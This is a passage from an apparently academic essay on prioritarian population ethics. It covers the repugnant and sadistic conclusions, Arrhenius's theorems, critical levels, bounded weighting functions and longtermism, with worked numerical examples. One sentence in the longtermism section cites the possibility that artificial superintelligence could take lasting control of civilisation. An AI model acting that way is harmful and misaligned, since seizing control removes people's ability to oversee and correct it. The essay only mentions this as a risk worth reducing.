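With larger additions, the final level can be as close to zero as we like. Prioritarians cannot object to step 2, because it amounts to a series of Pigou-Dalton transfers followed by a gain for everyone, so they have to either reject mere addition or accept something very close to the repugnant conclusion.

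Rejecting mere addition leads to the sadistic conclusion on a wide range of views, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, prove. Their class is defined by how a view compares populations in which everyone is equally well off. The value of n people at level a must be

f(n) × (a − γ)

where γ is a fixed reference level and f is a positive function that never decreases as n grows. If f(n) = n, this gives the critical-level ranking of equal populations, and if f is constant it gives the average ranking. The results hold after any continuous, increasing transformation of well-being that keeps the neutral level at zero. A strictly concave g with g(0) = 0 qualifies, so the theorem covers total, critical-level and average prioritarianism.

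The theorem also assumes a limit property. As more and more people at some level κ are added to any group, the whole population must eventually be at least as good as one where everyone is slightly below κ, and no better than one where everyone is slightly above κ. So the original group's good or bad fortune eventually stops affecting these comparisons. Any complete and transitive ranking in the class that has this property and avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic conclusion.

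When γ is positive, the proof starts with a large population well above γ. Adding one bad life makes it roughly as good as a population whose members are all equally well off and still above γ. Adding a vast number of people between zero and γ instead makes it roughly as good as one whose members are all equally well off but below γ. Adding the bad life is therefore better. When γ is zero or negative, a view avoids the repugnant conclusion only if f has an upper limit. Large populations are then ranked almost entirely by how well off people are, and adding many barely good lives lowers that level more than adding one bad life does.

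Views that avoid the repugnant and sadistic conclusions have other implications that prioritarians would reject. Theodore Sider described a view that gives full weight to the best-off person with a good life, a fraction k to the next, k² to the one after, and so on. With k at ½, it ranks (110, 85) above (100, 100), although the second distribution is equal and has a larger total. Another view considers only the worst-off person, so a gain to anyone else counts for nothing.

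Sakamoto (2023) shows that some rankings outside this class avoid both conclusions while respecting Pigou-Dalton and the principle that benefiting some people without harming others is an improvement. However, strengthening the requirements for avoiding the conclusions brings back a conflict involving an independence axiom, which belongs to the same family as separability. Someone who wants a ranking to show concern for the worse off may therefore be able to avoid both conclusions, but this approach is less promising for someone who wants to keep the prioritarian reason for that concern.

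### Arrhenius's conditions

Arrhenius's theorems, the best known in this field, replace mere addition with weaker principles. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) presents a version that uses five conditions and does not assume that every pair of populations can be compared.

| Condition | What it requires | Prioritarian views that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | An equal population is better than another of the same size if all its members are better off than anyone in the other. | Total, critical-level, average |
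| General non-extreme priority | Lifting enough people from barely good to excellent lives makes up for a slight loss to one person, however badly off. | Total, critical-level, average |
| Non-elitism | A slight loss to one of the best off is worth it if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level. | Total, critical-level, average |
| Weak non-sadism | Some number of bad lives is so bad that adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good. | Total |
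| Weak quality addition | Whoever else exists, adding some excellent lives is at least as good as adding some awful lives and any number of barely good ones. | Critical-level, average |

The first three conditions compare populations of the same size, so neither the critical level nor the averaging affects them. Prioritarians must accept all three. Non-elitism requires less concern for the worse off than they already have, and non-extreme priority rules out only an absolute priority that no sum of finite values could express. Prioritarians must therefore reject one of the last two conditions. Total prioritarians must reject weak quality addition, because enough barely good lives can outweigh both the excellent lives and the awful ones. Critical-level and average prioritarians must reject weak non-sadism.

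Thomas found an error in the proof of this theorem but thinks a slight, uncontroversial strengthening of the premises would fix it. The error does not help prioritarians, since each of the three views fails one of the conditions whether or not the theorem holds.

### Accepting the sadistic conclusion

Critical-level prioritarians could accept the sadistic conclusion and deny that it is as bad as it sounds. If it is bad to create a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living, it is unsurprising that some other bad additions are less bad. A life at −1 is almost as good as a life at 1, and it does not seem absurd to prefer adding one person at −1 to adding a million people at 1.

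This is a fair answer in mild cases, but not in severe ones. When the choice is between thirteen people at 21 and one person at −100, the bad life is much worse than the others. The answer also assumes that a life at 21 makes the world worse, even though it is good for the person who lives it and harms nobody. People who reject the repugnant conclusion need not believe this. They may hold only the much weaker view that such lives cannot outweigh excellent ones.

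Besides, accepting the sadistic conclusion is worthwhile only if doing so avoids the repugnant one. In *Repugnant conclusions* (2021), Spears and Budolfson argue that views thought to avoid the repugnant conclusion still imply a version of it when lives are added to an existing population. Take the average view, and suppose that a hundred people are at −75. Adding ten people at 300 raises the average priority-weighted value from −5 to about −3.64, but adding thirty people at 21 raises it to about −3.62. The average view therefore prefers adding the thirty mediocre lives to adding the ten excellent ones, whereas the total view would require 101 mediocre lives to outweigh the ten. The usual definition of the repugnant conclusion excludes this case because it compares whole populations, with nobody else in the background. But if preferring the mediocre lives is repugnant when nobody else exists,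 it does not seem less repugnant when a hundred other people, whom we cannot affect, are miserable.

The critical-level view avoids this reversal because it is separable, so adding lives at 21 lowers its sum no matter who else exists. This gives prioritarians who accept the sadistic conclusion a strong reason to choose a critical level over an average.

### Ranges and vague critical levels

Another reply replaces the single critical level with a range, say from 0 to 44. One population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as great at every critical level in the range. If neither population meets this test, the two are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Adding four people at 21 is better than adding one at −19 when c is 0 but worse when c is 44, so the two additions are incommensurable. A population of 101 people at 21 is also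 incommensurable with one of ten people at 300. With this range, adding bad lives is never better than adding good ones, and no number of lives below 44 is better than a population of excellent lives.

Thornley's main objection is that lives within the range can cancel out any amount of good or bad, which John Broome calls greediness. For example, one population might have ten people at −100, and another ten people at 300 and 103 people at 1. The lives at 1 contain a little happiness and nothing bad. At a critical level of 0, the second population is far better. At a critical level of 44, its value is about −120.9, slightly below the first population's −120. The range view therefore implies that a population in which everyone has a good life is not better than one in which everyone is in agony. This seems to me as hard to believe as the sadistic conclusion. The range view also fails the last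 two conditions in Arrhenius's theorem, because each requires one addition to be at least as good as another, and neither of two incommensurable additions is at least as good as the other.

Thornley's own proposal places the imprecision in how the goods and bads within a life are weighed against each other. On this view, only a life with nothing good or bad in it is strictly neutral, and the sadistic conclusion doesn't follow. But lives with a little happiness and no suffering count as positive at every exchange rate between goods and bads, so enough of them are better than any population of excellent lives.

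Parfit came to think that populations might be only imprecisely comparable because the quality of the best things in life conflicts with other values, such as total well-being. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius replies that a life can be barely worth living and still contain all of the best things. For example, someone might have sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering. If a large enough population of such lives is better than one of excellent lives, then so is an equally large population of dull lives that are slightly better overall. Parfit's suggestion helps prioritarians even less, because their view ranks outcomes by well-being alone and so includes no other value that could conflict with well-being.

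Thomas argues that vagueness weakens many of the impossibility theorems. They resemble the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to matter but removing enough leaves no heap. Several theorems likewise move from excellent lives to barely good ones by small steps, each of which looks acceptable. If it is vague where the trade-off between quality and numbers stops being worthwhile, there may be no step that is definitely wrong.

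The dilemma for additive views is harder to soften by appealing to vagueness, because its proof has no chain of small steps. Even if it is vague which critical level is correct, the proof applies to each precise candidate, so the view definitely implies the repugnant or the sadistic conclusion, though it may be indefinite which. If all the candidates are above zero, the view definitely implies the sadistic conclusion. For example, if the candidates range from 20 to 44, adding 24 people at 10 is worse on every candidate than adding one person at −100. Thomas concedes that the models used to show that vagueness is a coherent response do not look very promising as theories of population, and that some pessimism is still warranted.

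## What priority weighting implies for the value of the long-term future

Longtermists think that the number of people who could live in the future gives us strong reason to protect it. Schmidt and Juijn (2023), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, distinguish two versions of the view. On the strong version, improving the expected value of the long-term future should be the key moral priority. On the weak version, it should be among our key priorities in at least some decisions. We could improve the future by making people's lives better or by increasing the number of people who live, for example by preventing early extinction. Giving priority to the worse off affects the value of these two improvements differently.

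### Better lives or more lives

Suppose a hundred people will live in the future, all at welfare level 300. One policy would raise them all to 476. Another would leave them at 300 and add 45 people at the same level. Under the running function, g(w) = √(w + 100) − 10, a life at 300 has a value of 10 and a life at 476 has a value of 14.

| View | Raise 100 people to 476 | Add 45 people at 300 | Extra people needed to match the first policy |
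|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 17,600 | 13,500 | about 59 |
| Total prioritarianism | 400 | 450 | 40 |
| Critical-level prioritarianism (c = 44) | 400 | 360 | 50 |

Total prioritarians prefer more people, while total utilitarians and these critical-level prioritarians prefer better lives. Raising a life from 300 to 476 adds only 4 to its priority-weighted value, because g is fairly flat at that level, whereas the first 176 units of a new life add about 6.6.

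This holds for any strictly concave g with g(0) = 0. For a total utilitarian, making everyone's life 1% better is worth as much as having 1% more people. For a total prioritarian, it is always worth less if lives are good, and at a welfare level of 300 it is worth about 0.75% more people. A critical level c raises the relative value of improving lives, because each new person adds less. With c at 44, the 1% improvement is worth 0.94% more people, and with c above about 56 it is worth over 1% more. But for a critical-level utilitarian with c at 44 it is worth 1.17% more people, so at a given critical level prioritarians still value adding people, relative to improving lives, more than utilitarians do.

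The effect can reverse if future people would be badly off. Raising a hundred people from −36 to 0 adds 200 on the running function, as much as creating 20 people at 300. A total utilitarian would value it only as much as creating 12 such people. Priority also gives us a reason to favour a poor present over a rich future, though not to discount the value of additional future lives, since a unit of wellbeing for someone at 21 today counts about 1.8 times as much as a unit for someone at 300 later.

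### A limit on what one life can contribute

The more quickly g flattens, the less it matters to improve lives that are already good. In the most extreme case, g has an upper limit. Stroppa uses such a limit to avoid the Monstrous Conclusion that, for any population, a population of one sufficiently well-off person would be better.

The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", who gains more from resources than everyone else loses by giving them up. In Nozick's case the others suffer and the result is very unequal, whereas in Stroppa's the others never exist, so harm and inequality cannot explain what is wrong. Parfit thought we could not imagine, even dimly, a life as good as the monster's. Stroppa replies that we cannot really imagine the enormous population in the repugnant conclusion either. In both cases we can still understand the claim that no amount would be enough.

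Total and average utilitarianism both imply the Monstrous Conclusion, and so does total prioritarianism if g is unbounded. On the running function, a hundred people at welfare 300 have a total value of 1,000, so a single person with welfare above 1,020,000 is better. Total utilitarianism requires only that the person's welfare be above 30,000, so this priority weighting raises the threshold but does not remove it.

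Stroppa calls the bounded alternative Asymptotic Prioritarianism. With g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/100), a life at wellbeing 300 has a value of 0.95, and no life can reach 1. Two lives at wellbeing 70 have a combined value of about 1.007, so together they are better than a single life at any level of wellbeing.

This function has the drawback of giving a kind of absolute priority to the worse off. The tiny benefit of raising someone from 0 to 1 adds about 0.00995, which is more than any benefit to someone at 462 could add, however large.

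Stroppa argues that prioritarians already accept something similar. Suppose that, whenever one person is sufficiently better off than another, we would rather give a benefit to the worse off than a 1% larger benefit to the better off. If we repeat this comparison further and further up the scale, the extra 1% compounds without limit. So there is some level so high that even a benefit a million times larger, or any other multiple, matters less there than the original benefit to the worse-off person. A still larger benefit to the person at that level would matter more if g is unbounded, but no benefit to them would be large enough if g is bounded.

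Anyone who rejects the Monstrous Conclusion must accept something like this. On their view, there is some population that no monster can beat. If the same people had bad enough lives, some monster would beat them. A series of small improvements leads from the bad lives back to the good ones, so one of these improvements must turn a population that some monster beats into one that no monster can. That small improvement must outweigh any further gain to a monster who is already sufficiently well off.

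Even so, the difference between the two kinds of function is large in practice. On the running function, one unit for someone at 0 outweighs a thousand units for another person only if the other person is above about 100 million. On the bounded function, one unit for someone at 0 outweighs a benefit of any size to someone at 462. We could replace the 100 in the exponent with a much larger number, but g would then be almost straight over ordinary lives and give the worse off little priority there.

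The bound also does not remove the repugnant conclusion from the total view. *Rank-additive population axiology* (Pivato 2018) cites the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that such paradoxes arise when something valuable shrinks in one dimension while growing without limit in another. A bounded g limits the value of each person's well-being but not the value of increasing the number of people. Stroppa considers it more promising to combine the bound with a critical level, or with a view that also limits the value of increasing the number of people. The first combination still implies the sadistic conclusion, and the second gives up separability.

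An upper bound on the value of each life can make population size matter far more to the value of the long-term future than further improvements in well-being. On the function above, a hundred people at 300 have a total value of about 95. Improving their lives without limit would add less than 5, while six more people at 300 would add 5.7. Even with a critical level of 44, adding nine people at 300 would be better than any improvement to the lives of the original hundred.

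### Futures that contain bad lives

So far every future life has been worth living. Suppose instead that a share p of future people are at −100 and the rest are at 300. The future has positive value only if

p < [g(300) − g(c)] / [g(300) − g(−100)]

where c is zero on the total view. For total prioritarians the threshold is 50%, since a life at 300 contributes 10 and a life at −100 contributes −10. With c at 44 the contributions are 8 and −12, so the threshold is 40%. Total utilitarians, who use well-being itself in place of g, get a threshold of 75%.

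If 60% of future lives are bad, average well-being is still 60, so a total utilitarian would want this future to happen, but a total prioritarian would think it better if none of these people ever lived. The prioritarian verdict applies the weak asymmetry, on which a bad life counts for more than an equally good one, to the survival of humanity.

These thresholds depend on the function and levels chosen for the example, so they do not establish how many bad lives would make extinction preferable. With g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/100), they would be about 36% on the total view and 22% with c at 44. Every strictly concave g with g(0) = 0 puts the total view's threshold below 75%, and a sufficiently curved one can put it as close to zero as we like.

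The same arithmetic applies if p is the probability that everyone in the future will be at −100, provided we apply g to the levels people end up with and then take the expected value, an approach called *ex post* prioritarianism.

Priority weighting also makes it more important to prevent bad lives in a future that is good overall. If ten people out of a hundred would be at −100, raising them to 300 is worth as much as creating 20 more people at 300 on the total prioritarian view, and 25 with c at 44. On the total utilitarian view, it is worth as much as creating about 13 more people at 300.

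### How much of the longtermist case survives

The best-known argument for strong longtermism relies on the very large number of beings who may exist in the future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use three estimates of the expected number, 10²⁴, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. Even on the lowest, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. They estimate that $100 spent on preventing pandemics would add 200 million, 200 or 0.02 future lives respectively. They compare this with helping people now by providing bed nets against malaria, which save 0.025 lives per $100.

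Priority weighting like that in the running example would hardly change these comparisons. Suppose a bed net saves a child's life, raising the child's lifetime well-being from 21 to 300. This adds 9 units of weighted value, while a new life at 300 adds 10, or 8 if c is 44. Such differences could matter on the lowest estimate, where the two programmes do similar amounts of good, but not where one does thousands of times more good than the other.

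Greaves and MacAskill's case for reducing extinction risk assumes that future people will on average have significantly positive welfare. Prioritarians need the stronger assumption that the average is positive after priority weighting, and critical-level prioritarians need the weighted average to exceed g(c). If 60% of lives are at −100 and the rest at 300, average well-being is positive, but a total prioritarian would prefer that humanity die out. Greaves and MacAskill therefore understate the change required when they hold that their argument needs only minor modifications under *ex post* prioritarianism because the actions they recommend reduce the risk of catastrophe.

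The argument is more robust when a large population will exist either way and we can affect how well its members live. Greaves and MacAskill's main example is artificial superintelligence, which could take lasting control of civilisation or help an authoritarian ruler to do so. They estimate that $100 spent on reducing this risk is worth 100 lives even with only 10¹⁴ future beings, though they concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports such figures. Improving such a future is good even if it would still be worse than extinction. For prioritarians, the value of an improvement depends on how well off its beneficiaries would otherwise be. On the running function, raising someone from −100 to 0 is worth as much as raising someone from 0 to 300.

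Schmidt and Juijn give a longtermist argument for reducing income inequality within rich countries, a policy that prioritarians tend to favour anyway. They argue, somewhat speculatively, that it would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by improving institutions and reducing polarisation, conflict and climate damage. Reducing inequality also has a more immediate benefit. Doubling a household's income is associated with about the same rise in life satisfaction at any income level, so moving one person from $10,000 to $20,000 raises life satisfaction about as much as moving another from $80,000 to $160,000, at an eighth of the cost. Prioritarians can add that the same gain in well-being counts for more if the recipient is worse off.

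Schmidt and Juijn's long-term argument assumes the total view. They argue that even people who reject this view should give it at least a small probability, and that the huge number of potential people will then make it dominate their decisions. But the stakes on critical-level views also scale with the number of people. If 45% of future lives are at −100 and the rest at 300, each future person adds an average of 1 on total prioritarianism and −1 with c at 44. Someone who finds the two views equally likely, and compares their values on this common scale, gets an expected value of zero however many people there are. Large numbers raise the stakes on both views, so they are no reason to follow one over the other. Adler held the total view in 2009 and later adopted a positive critical level, a change that could therefore reverse the verdict on whether a future like this should exist.

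### Average and variable-value views in a large world

The weight that average prioritarianism gives to the size of the future can depend on people and animals whose lives we cannot affect. Size seems to matter much less if the hundred people at 300 are the only people who ever live, because raising them to 476 increases the average from 10 to 14, while adding more people at 300 leaves it unchanged.

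In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) prove that many non-additive views behave like additive ones when this background population is large enough. Average utilitarianism comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level at the background's average well-being. They also show that an egalitarian view that ranks populations exactly as average prioritarianism does comes to agree with a critical-level prioritarian view. Its critical level is the well-being w at which g(w) equals the background's average value of g. For example, if half of the background is at −36 and half at 44, the critical level is 0, although average well-being is 4.

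Adding N background lives at 0 to the running example shows the change. Raising the hundred people to 476 then gives an average of 1,400/(N + 100), and adding 45 people at 300 gives 1,450/(N + 145). Raising the hundred is better when N is below 1,160. Above that, adding people is better, so an average prioritarian agrees with a total prioritarian, although the options affect the same future people as before.

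Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is huge. If 10¹¹ mammals have been alive at any given time in the last 66 million years, and each lived about ten years, then about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived in that period. If the background consists mainly of small animals with short lives, its average well-being is probably close to zero and may be negative. Average prioritarianism would then have a critical level near or below zero, and would imply something close to the repugnant conclusion that its supporters hoped to avoid.

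How much this matters depends on the size of the future population. A population of 10¹⁴ is small compared with the number of past mammals, but one of 10²⁴ is not, and at that size the average view becomes much less sensitive to further additions. Life elsewhere in the universe could make the background population even larger, but Tarsney and Thomas take no position on whether it exists.

An average prioritarian could count only people in the part of the world our actions can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead two people with the same values and information to work against each other, because they act at different times and so count different populations.

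Variable-value views, such as Ng's combination of the total and average views, face a related problem. *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (Spears and Stefánsson, 2024) finds that two leading views of this kind are "nearly totalist" under realistic assumptions. An earlier version, *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (2021), requires that adding someone with an excellent life by present standards, such as a professor in a rich country, not make the world worse. It also assumes that the future will be long and that average well-being over all of history will be higher than it has been so far.

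We can apply this requirement to the prioritarian version of Ng's view. Suppose 10¹⁴ people will live at 300, and the professor is at 125, where g is 5. Adding the professor lowers the average slightly, so the factor by which Ng multiplies the average must still be growing fast enough at 10¹⁴ people to make up for the loss. A factor that grows this fast has barely begun to level off at much smaller populations. With Ng's factor, 10.7 trillion people at 21 are better than a trillion at 300, whereas under total prioritarianism just over 10 trillion are enough.

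The argument loses its force if the future is short or poor. It does not apply to total and critical-level prioritarianism, because they are separable. But a variable-value view offers much less than it seems to for someone who hopes to limit how much population size matters while still valuing the addition of people with excellent lives.

### When we do not know who will exist

All these calculations apply g to the well-being of whoever comes to exist. Some prioritarians object that we owe priority to particular people. Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, discusses a case in which either Ann or Bob will exist, with equal probability. One option gives whoever exists a well-being of 49. The other gives Ann 0 if she exists and Bob slightly more than 98 if he does.

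If Bob would be at 100, the second, risky option has the higher expected well-being, 50 against 49. But on the running function its expected value is about 2.07, against 2.21 for the first, safe option, so an *ex post* prioritarian chooses the safe option. They would also do so if Ann were going to exist either way, even though the risky option would then be better for her in expectation. Nebel thinks that treating the two situations alike ignores an important difference, because a risk taken for Ann's own sake can be justified to her in a way that a risk taken for Bob's sake cannot.

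On Nebel's person-affecting prioritarianism, someone has a complaint if another option would have made them better off and our choice did not maximise their expected well-being given that they exist. The complaint is stronger the more they lose and the worse off they are. We should choose the option with the weakest expected complaints or, if nobody would have a complaint, the impartially best one. The view favours the safe option when Ann and Bob are different people and the risky one when both possible futures are Ann's.

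The complaint-based view offers less guidance about the distant future. If different people will exist depending on what we do, none of them could have been better off under another option, so none of them has a complaint. Nebel counts it as an advantage that the view does not imply the repugnant conclusion, since people who never exist cannot complain. But the choice then depends on what is impartially best, and if we use the total view to decide that, the repugnant conclusion returns. Someone created with a life at −100 would also have no complaint, unless we add a complaint against being created with a life not worth living, which Nebel mentions as an option.
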